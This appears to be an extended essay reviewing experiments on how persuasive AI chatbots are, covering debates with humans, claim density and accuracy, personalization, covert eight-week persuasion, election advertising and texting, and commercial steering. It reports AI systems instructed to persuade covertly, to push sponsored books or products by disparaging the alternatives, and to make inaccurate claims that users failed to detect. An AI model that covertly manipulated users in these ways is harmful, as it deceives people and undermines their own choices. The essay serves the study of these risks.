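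The setting favored the AI in some ways. All the conversations were in text between strangers, the software blocked pasting, and people could not begin typing until the other side had replied. A canvasser who normally works door to door could not use her voice or face, which may have taken away much of her skill. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite recent studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, but those studies do not show how a canvasser would do in person against a chatbot. Friends and doctors, whom people already know and trust, might also do better than the humans in these experiments. The experiments do show that a text conversation can be more persuasive than one with a skilled human.

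### What happened when the AI slowed down

The researchers suspected that the AI was winning because it wrote so much so quickly. In the first experiment, debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. So in the second experiment, they added a version of the AI that wrote at a human pace and compared it with the ordinary AI and the coached debaters.

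Delaying each reply by about 92 seconds was easy. Controlling the length was harder, because models that get an instruction to write about 50 words often write more or fewer. The researchers therefore changed the instruction every day according to what the model had written so far:

$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t \bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the message length the researchers asked for on day $t$, $\bar{E}$ is the debaters' average length, $\bar{M}_t$ is the model's average so far, and $p_t$ is the share of planned conversations already finished. If the debaters averaged 51 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of conversations, the formula gives (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45. The researchers then ask for 45 words from that point on, which brings the overall average to 51 if the model complies. In the experiment, the slowed AI averaged 55 words.

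The ordinary AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points. The slowed AI tied with them, with a difference of 0.0 points and an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Its conversations had nearly as many turns as the ordinary AI's (6.4 and 6.5), so the ordinary AI's lead did not come from having more turns. The researchers assigned participants at random, so we can be fairly confident that pace and length caused the lead.

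The ordinary AI's extra words included more fact-checkable claims, such as a statement that a policy costs a certain amount. An automated system counted about 37 of these claims per conversation for the ordinary AI and about 12 for the slowed AI. Slowing the AI down most reduced participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned, each by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much. They found the slowed AI more humanlike.

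Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in how persuasive the groups were. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and humans shrank to 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. An AI and a human who made the same number of claims seemed about equally persuasive. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

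Experiments that varied the AI's instructions rather than its writing speed also support this explanation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that a prompt to provide facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only asked the model to be as persuasive as it could. Prompts to imitate deep canvassing or appeal to the person's moral values did worse than the simple prompt. When Lin and colleagues told their chatbots to avoid facts, the gap between the opposing chatbots fell from 10.0 points to about 4 in Canada, and from 9.9 to about 2 in Poland.

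The number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness, though. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase from about three to between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 and only tied with them. If only the number of claims mattered, it should have won by a few points. So either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or the debaters were doing something else that the count doesn't capture. When the researchers included the slowed AI in their analysis, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than an AI making the same number of claims, a difference just short of statistical significance.

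It is also unclear why making more claims would persuade people more. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that each claim might add a little, that more claims might raise the chance of including one that a particular person responds to, or that people might treat a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If each claim adds a little, the effects of an assistant's brief answers to one question a day might add up to a lot over a year. If people are impressed by the length of the list, short answers might have much less effect.

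Each additional claim adds less persuasion than the one before. Across the groups, persuasion rises by about the same amount each time the number of claims triples. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points, so another 4 would take well over 100 claims in one conversation. Few people could follow that many in 14 minutes, and I don't expect the pattern to continue that far.

### Inaccurate claims

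If facts persuade, a skeptic could say that AI mostly changes minds in the way we would want, by informing people. On this view, the assistant helps people reach the preferences they would have if they knew more, as when Dana learned about the express bus.

This is hard to accept because, in the experiments with expert persuaders, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Participants apparently couldn't tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up, and participants felt they had learned just as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

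Accuracy also tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. An AI fact-checker, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims in the 2025 experiments as accurate. But when the researchers prompted one version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. In the election experiments, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, according to Nature Asia.

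These results don't show that lying persuades people better than telling the truth. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues instructed one model to use made-up information, and it was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary information prompt. After accounting for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that inaccurate claims made a model more persuasive. Most likely, a model trying to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones, and people don't notice. This means that training a model to persuade does little to make it accurate, so developers have to ensure accuracy some other way.

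### Tailored messages and larger models

So far, experiments favor the skeptics on the common worry that AI will be persuasive because it knows its audience. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages for individual readers using data about them, and these were no more persuasive overall than generic ones. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that neither customized nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

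Their result on interactive messages conflicts with the 2025 experiments, in which conversation clearly beat a written message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues note that their own result contrasts sharply with those of recent smaller studies. Their large sample also let them measure the effect of personalization precisely. They tried giving the model a person's initial opinion and reasons, training it on conversations labeled with nine more facts about each person, such as age and party, and using a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point.

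This fits Coppock and colleagues' finding that advertisements have similar effects on very different people. If the same argument works on nearly everyone, knowing who is reading doesn't help much. And in a conversation, people soon tell the model what they think, even if it starts with no information about them.

But someone's age, party and a paragraph of their reasons are a small part of what an assistant could learn from a year of their questions. The Polish experiment found no significant difference between a personalized chatbot and one that wasn't, but its interval included differences of several points either way. We know that basic personal data adds little to a chatbot's persuasiveness in a single political conversation. We know much less about the effect of detailed knowledge of a person, or about nonpolitical choices.

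The evidence on model size is similar. An earlier paper by Hackenburg and others states its result in its title, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025). In conversation, larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them.

Skeptics who conclude that AI persuasion is near its limit overlook post-training, the stage when developers adjust a model's behavior after it has learned from large amounts of text. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size but with different post-training differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The researchers also trained a model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change someone's mind most, then sent that reply. This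 raised the effect of open models by 2.3 points and made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. It added only 0.6 points for leading commercial models.

Combining the best model, prompt, personalization and post-training gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. The number of claims was again part of the explanation. These combinations produced 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with 5.6 on average, and 30% of those 22.5 claims were inaccurate.

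### From attitudes to actions

Moving a slider on a screen takes little effort, so skeptics can reasonably ask whether these effects extend to what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested this in the petition experiments described in the first section. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their real name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organization behind the petition. The AI conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, it also led people to give about 8 pence more of their study bonus to the organization.

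These are not small effects, and the participants signed real petitions. But signing takes a minute, and they were already at a computer, cooperating with researchers. The experiments can't show whether an AI could persuade someone to change jobs or get vaccinated.

The near-zero correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing (see the first section) is a problem for the claim-density explanation, or at least limits it. How much participants said they had learned closely tracked the change in their attitudes (a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment), but not the number of signatures (−0.15). The prompt to provide facts still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies. Signing didn't differ much between strategies, so the near-zero correlation is less surprising than it sounds. But it means that a study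 of attitudes is a poor guide to which AI will change behavior most.

AI kept its advantage over humans when the outcome was an action in the fourth experiment with expert persuaders. In that experiment, 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children competed with an AI to get people to donate from a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The researchers prompted the AI to explain what an individual donation achieves, rather than to provide facts about the issue in general. Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven kinds of persuasion the researchers asked about, though people who have just given money away may rate everything about the conversation more highly. The stakes were small here too, and when the researchers offered a new bonus months later,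 they could no longer detect an effect on donations (see the section on how persuasion fades).

In the petition experiments, the people whose attitudes changed were mostly those who had not already supported the cause, while those who signed because of the AI were mostly existing supporters. Suppose Dana has always liked trees, and she signs a petition to protect them after talking with an assistant. A survey might find no change in her attitude toward trees. But she now prefers signing to not signing, and an assistant that learned her preferences from her choices would record this as a new preference.

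## Whether people are persuaded when nobody pays them to talk

Nearly everyone in the studies of conversational AI took part because researchers paid them. They talked about a subject someone else had chosen, and they stayed until the end. Outside a study, a person can ignore a campaign's message, close the window, or ask the chatbot about something else. This is probably the best current argument that AI influence is weak, because a skeptic can accept every result so far and still point out that the researchers paid for attention that persuaders usually can't get.

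Simon thinks AI models have become very good at persuasion, by which he means giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. He distinguishes this from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving people. Persuasion is also now very cheap, because a campaign needs fewer people to do it. But an argument can't persuade people who never hear it, and he expects this and several other bottlenecks to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future. He applies this to good uses as well as bad ones, so anyone who finds him convincing should also expect less from chatbots that try to help people quit smoking or give up a conspiracy theory.

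Every campaign and intelligence agency in the world can use models that beat champion debaters in a study. Tadepalli argues that if this ability worked outside studies, there would be signs of it, and he finds none. He thinks this difference between studies and the real world matters beyond politics. AI progress is easiest to measure on tasks with checkable answers, and persuasion is one of the few vaguer tasks where we can compare test results with real-world effects. If the results don't carry over here, they may not carry over to other vague tasks, such as AI research.

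His inference depends on our being able to notice an effect if there were one, which the 2026 elections put in doubt. It is also early to look for one, because campaigns have had little time to use models that are more persuasive than humans. The study with champion debaters came out in June 2026, five months before his essay, and a review he cites of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 found AI only about as persuasive as humans on average.

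### What attention costs

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, put a price on attention. They use a distinction from the political scientist John Zaller between receiving a message and accepting it. In its simplest form, the average effect on a population is

$$\text{average effect} = r \times a$$

where $r$ is the share of people who receive the message and $a$ is the average effect on those who do. Paid survey experiments set $r$ close to 1 and measure $a$. If it costs $c$ to get one person to receive the message, and $a$ is the share of recipients who change their vote, then each changed vote costs $c / a$.

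Chen and colleagues ran two survey experiments and a simulation of a real campaign. According to Simon, they estimated that persuading a voter by chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the price of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving of roughly a quarter to a half is modest for a technology that produces arguments almost for free, presumably because the campaign still has to find people who will listen. If one conversation in 25 changed a vote, a campaign willing to pay up to $50 per vote could spend at most $2 to start each conversation. Better or cheaper models would not make people more willing to start one.

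These dollar figures depend heavily on the value of $a$. Kalla and Broockman's best guess for contact near a general election was one persuaded voter in 800. At that rate, $100 per persuaded voter works out to about 12 cents per contact, far less than a home visit costs. The $100 figure must therefore apply to very cheap contact or to voters who are easier to persuade.

### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

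Joshua Kalla, who worked on both the campaign review and the cost estimate, has since published a much more direct test, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla 2026). Researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that argued against their existing view of a certain economic policy whenever it came up naturally in conversation, without telling them it was doing so. The second group used the same kind of chatbot without this modification. The third group also used an unmodified chatbot, but then had one openly persuasive conversation. The researchers registered their plans before the experiment, which made it harder to pick a convenient analysis afterward.

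Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a question with two possible answers. On a 0–100 scale where ratings had an SD of 25 points, they would be shifts of 0.85 and 9 points.

The nine points are close to what survey experiments usually find, so the small covert effect can't be explained by unusually stubborn participants or a policy on which nobody changes their mind. An AI could persuade these people in a conversation about the policy, but it hardly persuaded them when it had to wait for the subject to come up.

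The covert effect may have been zero. If the three groups were the same size and the researchers did not adjust for people's earlier answers, the margin of error would be about 0.085 SD, so the true effect could lie between −0.05 and 0.12. Adjusting for earlier answers would narrow this range. Even 0.12 is only a third of the effect of one open conversation.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. The result is discouraging for anyone hoping to swing a vote by secretly instructing a chatbot. Whether it also shows that covert influence is weak depends on how often the policy came up, which isn't given in the paper's abstract.

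By the formula from the last subsection, if the whole effect came from people the chatbot discussed the policy with, the average effect on them is 0.034 divided by their share of the group.

| Share of the group with whom the policy came up | Implied effect on those people (SD) | Compared with one open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 | 9% |
| 50% | 0.068 | 19% |
| 25% | 0.136 | 38% |
| 9.4% | 0.36 | 100% |

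If the policy came up with everybody, the chatbot's covert arguments had almost no effect. If it came up with one person in eleven, those arguments could be as strong as open ones, and the average effect is small because people don't talk to chatbots much about economic policy. The average is the same in both cases, so the difference doesn't matter to a campaign manager, but it does matter to someone who wants to know how much an assistant influences people on the things they do ask it about.

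Researchers with the conversation logs could make a fairer comparison by including only the people in each group who raised the policy at least once. Some users of the unmodified chatbot must have raised the policy too. The modified chatbot behaved differently only after the policy came up, so the people who raised it should be alike on average in both groups. The result would apply only to people who bring up economic policy with a chatbot, and they probably care about it more than most.

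### Other reasons for the small effect

Besides exposure, a second possible explanation is that a persuader does worse when it hides its aim, which two other studies make unlikely. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued with people who believed a conspiracy theory. When researchers told participants beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them, their belief still fell by 9.1 points. That drop was an estimated 1.8 points smaller than with the ordinary version, with a range from 6.1 points smaller to 2.5 points larger. So openness made little difference or made the AI somewhat less persuasive.

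*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing persuasive intent did reduce persuasion. The study used 60 UK policy positions on which earlier AI conversations had been especially persuasive. Before the chat, some participants saw a card that disclosed the chatbot's intent and showed its actual instructions, and banners above and below the message window repeated the disclosure. The two studies had different results on whether disclosure weakens persuasion, but neither suggests that it helps. If anything, hiding its aim should have given the covert chatbot an advantage.

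But hiding an aim also limits what a chatbot can write. The AI that beat the debaters made about 37 fact-checkable claims in 14 minutes. If a chatbot did this when somebody mentioned taxes in passing, the person would soon notice its aim. In *Just the Facts*, a version of the AI that did not use facts reduced belief by only 3.8 points. A covert persuader that slips in a sentence here and there may be more like this version than like the AI that beat the debaters.

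Timing may also explain some of the gap between 0.034 and 0.36. The open conversation came after the eight weeks of ordinary use, but a covert argument could have come at any point during them. One made in the second week would have had a month or more to fade by the end (see the section on how persuasion fades).

### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

The US midterm elections of November 3, 2026 are the obvious place to look for the effects Tadepalli expects. In a 2026 article on why AI advertising and foreign interference apparently changed so little, the Singapore news outlet CNA reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified close to 300 AI-generated ads, most of them sponsored by Republicans. Campaigns and their allies spent more than $187 million promoting the ads, up from about $50,000 in 2024.

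The Democrats won a landslide, as many polls had predicted. In Texas, the Democrat James Talarico beat the Republican Ken Paxton, whose campaign had released an AI video showing Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon. Another AI video showed Abdul El-Sayed laughing at cards celebrating the September 11 attacks, and he won in Michigan.

This is weaker evidence for the skeptics than it looks, because an election has no control group. Talarico won after the Bible video, but nobody knows what his margin would have been without it. A candidate whose AI advertisements gained him two points could still lose by six, and his loss would look the same as if the advertisements had done nothing. His opponent's advertisements, the economy and the president's popularity also affect the result. Campaigns may also spend most where they are already in trouble, which would make advertising appear to cause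 defeat.

The accuracy of the polls doesn't settle the question either. Voters persuaded by an advertisement in September would have told pollsters their new preference in October, so the final polls would have included the effect and still matched the result.

The advertisements are also a poor test of an assistant's influence because they aren't conversations. The 2016 experiments had already found that ordinary advertisements had small effects, and many of the AI advertisements were bad. Researchers and campaign strategists told reporters that the AI advertisements often altered real photographs or showed scenes too absurd to believe, and that voters may have seen them as manipulative.

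The foreign influence campaigns are better evidence for Simon's point about attention. Graphika, a company that analyzes social networks, found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. The Russian operation Doppelgänger published more than 150,000 posts on X, used over 1,000 automated accounts to boost them, and targeted American, Israeli and French elections at once. US intelligence agencies judged that foreign efforts to sway voters were minimal overall. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that an operation first has to reach people and that most small ones fail to, though they do better when influencers or politicians share their material.

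But we would expect to hear mostly about the failures. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist, noted in the same article that some operations may have gone unnoticed and that their targets have reasons to keep quiet. Ahmed worries more about a slow loss of trust in institutions, as people who know that fakes exist begin to dismiss real evidence. That loss would not show up in an election result either.

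### Campaign chatbots that text first

Some campaigns did use conversational AI, by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes systems that campaigns supply with approved material and instructions for talking with voters. The systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in West Virginia, uses them even though he describes himself as "personally pretty against AI".

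Text conversations with voters are much closer to the laboratory experiments than a video of a defaced Bible is, except that nobody pays the voters to reply. One firm reports sending more than 3 million texts and having more than 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 86 texts. The firm benefits from reporting large numbers, so the real ratio is unlikely to be much better.

Even a strong persuader changes few votes if few people talk to it. In the US election experiment, about one person in 25 changed their stated vote after talking with a chatbot. If the 35,000 texting conversations had worked that well, they would have changed about 1,400 votes across all the races the firm worked on, or about one for every 2,100 texts. People who answer a campaign's text may also be more interested in politics than most, and so have firmer views. The changed votes could still matter in a very close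 local race.

### When people ask the assistant first

Unlike the persuaders in all these cases, an assistant doesn't have to look for an audience. People ask it questions and usually read the answers because they wanted them.

Some of these questions are about how to vote. In October 2026, researchers at Yale had about 2,500 adults from 35 states with Senate races use ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini to learn about the election the way they normally look for information. All of them already used a chatbot at least once a week. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*, a news report on the experiment, most wanted basic facts, such as who was running, but 36% asked for help choosing a candidate. Some explained their priorities and asked the chatbot to compare them with the candidates' programs.

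When people asked for a choice without giving their own views, only Grok recommended a candidate with any regularity, in 14% of conversations. Once people shared their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, with the other two chatbots in between.

These figures seem to contradict the Princeton audit described in the first section, in which CITP found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Most of the difference is probably because CITP's participants all asked the same prepared questions, while the Yale participants could keep talking and tell the chatbot what they cared about. An audit with prepared questions may therefore miss much of the advice people get.

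The 36% comes from regular users taking part in a study about elections, so it doesn't describe Americans in general. The Pew Research Center found in October that 8% of US adults had used chatbots for election information during the 2026 campaign. Another survey put the share who have used AI for this purpose at 40%, and CITP attributes the gap to how the question was asked. Even 8% is about 20 million people, far more than one firm's 35,000 text conversations could have reached. People who never open a chatbot still see AI answers in search engines, where 65% of Americans report seeing AI summaries at least sometimes. The experiment on search summaries in the first section found that they can change attitudes.

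A skeptic can reply that answering a question is a service rather than an attempt to persuade. A voter who asks which candidate best matches her views gets help acting on preferences she already has. The Yale researchers did not measure whether the recommendations were accurate or slanted, so nobody knows how good this help was. But the chatbot can still change whom she votes for, because it decides which of her priorities to weigh most heavily and which of a candidate's positions to mention. The researchers also observed that the follow-up questions a chatbot asks affect what people tell it, and so what it recommends.

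### Influence without an argument

The clearest evidence that an AI can influence people while they are focused on something else comes from a writing experiment published in *Science Advances* in 2026. Researchers from Cornell and several other universities had about 2,500 people use an AI to help them write about subjects such as the death penalty. The researchers set the AI to lean left on capital punishment and genetically modified crops, and right on fracking and voting rights for convicts. *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, a report on the study by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, says that participants' own views moved toward the AI's, whichever way it leaned. The AI's suggestions had more influence than similar suggestions shown as fixed text.

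The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterward, but neither reduced the effect. (The section on how people resist advice covers whether warnings and labels help in general.) Nobody needed to win the participants' attention for an argument here, because they were using the AI to write their own essays.

An experiment in *PNAS Nexus* (2026) also removed the intention to persuade. People read summaries of history that an AI model had produced by default, with no instruction to favor any side, and the summaries moved their opinions slightly. The small effect supports the skeptics. But nobody had to plan it, so no campaign budget limits how often it happens, and it could happen whenever someone asks an assistant about a historical event.

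These experiments answer only part of the objection about attention. Researchers still chose the topics and recruited the participants. A person who never writes about the death penalty will never receive a slanted suggestion about it, so the topic still has to come up, as in the eight-week experiment. The experiments do show that once a topic comes up, an AI can have an effect without an open argument or a willing listener. This makes it somewhat more likely that the eight-week effect was small because the policy rarely came up. But UNN does not give the size of the effect on writers, so the two studies are hard to compare.

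### How far the eight-week result reaches

The eight-week experiment is the best evidence available on the worry that somebody could secretly instruct a popular chatbot to argue against its users' beliefs about a political issue. When people used the chatbot normally, this moved about one person in a hundred to the other side, or perhaps nobody. Survey experiments suggested a far larger effect, so skeptics are right to object when someone presents a laboratory effect as an election forecast.

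Even so, the cost argument looks different for a company that runs an assistant, because a campaign must pay to start each conversation, while the company's users start them without being paid. If the one-point shift is real, an assistant with 50 million users could move 500,000 people on one policy at almost no cost, which could matter in a close referendum. It matters much less to whether an assistant can serve a person's preferences, because 99 people in 100 would still prefer the same policy as before.

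The experiment also tested only arguments against views people already held. Existing assistants seem to lean toward their users' views instead. When CITP turned on ChatGPT's memory, its answers moved 0.10 SD toward the user's own party. The researchers found no real change in its sources or tone, so the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasize. An assistant that leans toward its users will convert very few of them, but it may keep them from changing their minds. Gitlin raised this objection to the early media studies.

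Many people also go weeks without discussing economic policy. Dana might not mention taxes to her assistant in two months, but if she asks it every weekday how to get to work, buses and cars will come up about forty times. The exposure argument itself therefore implies that the assistant has far more chances to influence how she travels than how she votes. She may also have no firm view about the bus to defend, like the people in the Massachusetts experiment who were undecided about psychedelic drugs.

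Kalla's point that a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation still holds for Dana, who can ignore its suggestion or stop asking. But the covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment waited for its topic to come up. An assistant that reads a person's calendar and plans her week can raise a topic itself, and the experiment did not test how people respond to that.

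## Whether findings about political opinions apply to tastes and values

Most of the experiments described so far measured political opinions, but the dispute is about preferences of every kind. Skeptics cite minimal effects on votes to argue that an assistant won't change what people want, while their opponents cite shifts of nine or ten points in opinions on government policies to argue that it will. Both inferences are unsafe unless opinions about taxation change in the same way as tastes in books or judgments of right and wrong.

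Suppose Dana asks her assistant which party to support in the next election and which of three hotels to book in a city she has never visited.

### Preferences that form during the conversation

Dana has voted for the same party for fifteen years. On Lin and colleagues' 100-point scale between two candidates, she might be at 15, close to her party's candidate. A 5-point shift, like the one in Canada and Poland, would move her to 20, and she would still vote for the same party.

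She has no ranking of the hotels. She wants somewhere cheap, quiet and central, and she hasn't decided which matters most. The table gives each hotel an invented score out of 10 for each quality.

| Hotel | Price | Quiet | Location | Total | Total if quiet counts double | Total if location counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station | 9 | 3 | 7 | 19 | 22 | 26 |
| Garden | 5 | 9 | 4 | 18 | 27 | 22 |
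| Old Town | 4 | 5 | 9 | 18 | 23 | 27 |

If the assistant asks whether noise keeps her awake, she will probably give more weight to quiet and book the Garden. If it asks whether she would like to walk to the museums, she will book the Old Town. If it asks nothing, she slightly prefers the Station. In each case she acts on her own preference, and the assistant hasn't argued for anything.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports this effect in a simulation with AI models in place of shoppers. Across 40 cases, a model choosing on the shopper's behalf picked the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question and 70% of the time after a question targeted to favor the sponsor. The targeted question left the simulated shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. No people took part, so the result shows only that the mechanism is possible.

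Political experiments mostly begin with opinions that people already hold or have just put into words. In the large UK study of 707 issues, Hackenburg and colleagues had participants rate their assigned issue on three questions and explain their view in writing before the AI tried to change it. People who have just defended a view may be harder to persuade than Dana, who has never thought about these hotels. In politics, she has also heard the other party's case for years, but nobody in the conversation about hotels argues for the Old Town.

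For these reasons, political findings may understate an assistant's influence on everyday choices. But people can lack strong views on a political question just as they can about hotels, as some did on the Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. And some travelers always book the cheapest room, whatever the assistant asks them.

### Experiments on purchases

The best evidence on purchases is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, the eBook study mentioned in the first section. In early 2026, two preregistered experiments had 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks each choose one from a catalog of 5,495. The researchers picked a random fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so people choosing at random would take a sponsored book about 20% of the time. About 400 people shopped in each of five ways.

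| How participants shopped | Share who chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page listing sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot listing sponsored books first but describing every book neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot trying to persuade them to take a sponsored book | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot trying to persuade them while hiding that it was doing so | 40.7% |

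Using a chatbot instead of searching did not by itself significantly change people's choices. Telling the chatbot to persuade people changed the choices of about 34 in 100, compared with the neutral chatbot. The comparable figure for stated votes in the American election experiment was about 4 in 100.

In the book study, the chatbot that hid its aim still changed about 14 choices in 100. Kalla's covert chatbot had far less effect on political views, but it had to wait for economic policy to come up, whereas everyone in the book study was already talking about books. Dana also raises the subject of hotels herself, so the objection about scarce attention hardly applies to her booking.

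The chatbots seem to have influenced choices mainly by making the alternatives less appealing. They attached caveats to the other books and described them briefly and flatly, and participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did this. The researchers didn't randomize these tactics, so they can't be sure the tactics caused the choices. Still, one would expect these tactics to work when nobody is arguing for the alternatives. If a chatbot dismissed Dana's party in one flat sentence, she would weigh that sentence against everything she already knows about the party.

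In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect with a simpler design and an older model, GPT-4. Participants talked with a shopping assistant that subtly favored one of two products, then made a hypothetical choice between them. About 36% would have chosen differently if the assistant had favored the other product. The steering also worked on people who noticed it.

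Werner and colleagues add that an assistant can create a wish as well as steer an existing one. In their example, someone is planning a weekend close to home. The chatbot mentions that the local weather is unpredictable, then that more interesting places with better weather are a short flight away. An assistant could similarly influence which city Dana visits, before she compares hotels.

Both experiments probably exaggerate what would happen in an ordinary shop. Nobody spent their own money, and participants in the eBook study were asked not to look up the books online, which many shoppers do when a recommendation sounds too enthusiastic. On the other hand, the sponsored books were chosen at random, and a real seller could promote the books each customer was most likely to want.

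### Knowing one's own tastes

Skeptics can reply that people are experts on what they like. Suppose Dana has slept in dozens of hotels and knows that traffic keeps her awake. If an AI assistant tells her that she won't mind a room above the tram stop, she has good evidence that it's wrong. She has no comparable experience of what a party's tax plan would do to the economy. On this argument, findings about political opinions overstate an assistant's influence on tastes.

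The eBook results are compatible with this. The chatbots searched the catalog for what each participant requested, and each search returned the five closest matches, one of them sponsored. A person who wanted a thriller therefore mostly chose among thrillers. The experiment shows that an AI can influence which thriller someone chooses, but not that it can turn a thriller reader into a romance reader, which would be much closer to the changes in preferences that alignment researchers worry about.

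Participants also didn't care much about the books. Only 30 to 39% kept their book rather than take a dollar, although the average book in the catalog cost $7.40. The rates were similar in all five groups, and the researchers conclude from this that the chatbots created genuine conviction. Indifference explains the rates at least as well. If most people would give up any of these books for a dollar, persuading them to switch titles is easy and is weak evidence about stronger tastes. It may still be good evidence about choices of detergent and many other things people buy.

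People can also learn from a bad choice. If the Station keeps Dana awake, she will book somewhere quieter next time and may trust her assistant less. A voter rarely gets such clear feedback, since one vote seldom decides an election and a policy's effects can take years to appear. So people are likely to recover faster from an assistant's bad advice about hotels than from its bad advice about political parties.

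This protects Dana against bad hotels but not adequate ones. If the Station is fine, she will never find out that she would have loved the Garden. An assistant could go uncorrected for years while always recommending acceptable hotels that pay for referrals. People also learn little from experience about purchases whose results are slow or hard to see, such as a pension fund.

No purchase experiment has tested how much using a product corrects AI's influence on the choice to buy it. In the eBook study, the researchers took all their measurements before anyone could have read the book, and a logistical problem later led them to pay participants its price instead of sending it. They did test whether learning about the influence changes people's minds, by telling participants which books were sponsored and letting them choose again between the book and the dollar. The share choosing the book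 fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had first chosen it, in the groups that had talked with persuasive chatbots. It fell by 1.2 points in the search group.

### Investments and supplements

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind directly tested whether results in one field predict results in another. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, two investment funds or two nutritional supplements. They either talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to favor one side, or read cards with one-sided arguments.

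The AI's advantage over the cards was largest on investments, smaller on policies and smallest on supplements. The result in one area did not reliably predict the results in the others. On investments, the AI also made people more willing to stake a small bonus on the strategy they had chosen. On supplements, it had no detectable effect on whether people gave up part of their bonus for a trial.

The researchers invented both the funds and the supplements, so nobody could have had an opinion about them beforehand. If unfamiliarity alone made people easy to persuade, the AI should have done better on supplements than on policies. Its poor result with supplements is evidence against a simple version of the hotel argument.

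It is weak evidence, because the cards were unusually persuasive on supplements. The researchers had presented those cards as reviews from focus groups, which people may trust more than the analysts' opinions on the investment cards. Participants may have been so easy to persuade that the cards alone produced most of the change. They also found the AI more repetitive on health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious. Similarly, if Dana reads twenty guest reviews of the Garden, the assistant may have little further effect on her.

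Participants in India also responded differently from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 statistical comparisons. Most of the political evidence comes from Western countries, so applying it to non-Western countries is as uncertain as applying it to other topics.

### Moral judgments

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* that five-minute conversations changed people's moral judgments for at least two weeks. Moral judgments seem less likely to shift than hotel bookings, because people feel more strongly about them. The study had only 53 participants, and 47 returned for the follow-up, so its results need repeating with far more people before anyone relies on them. The researchers recruited participants through advertisements and emails at the University of Hong Kong, and most were in their early twenties.

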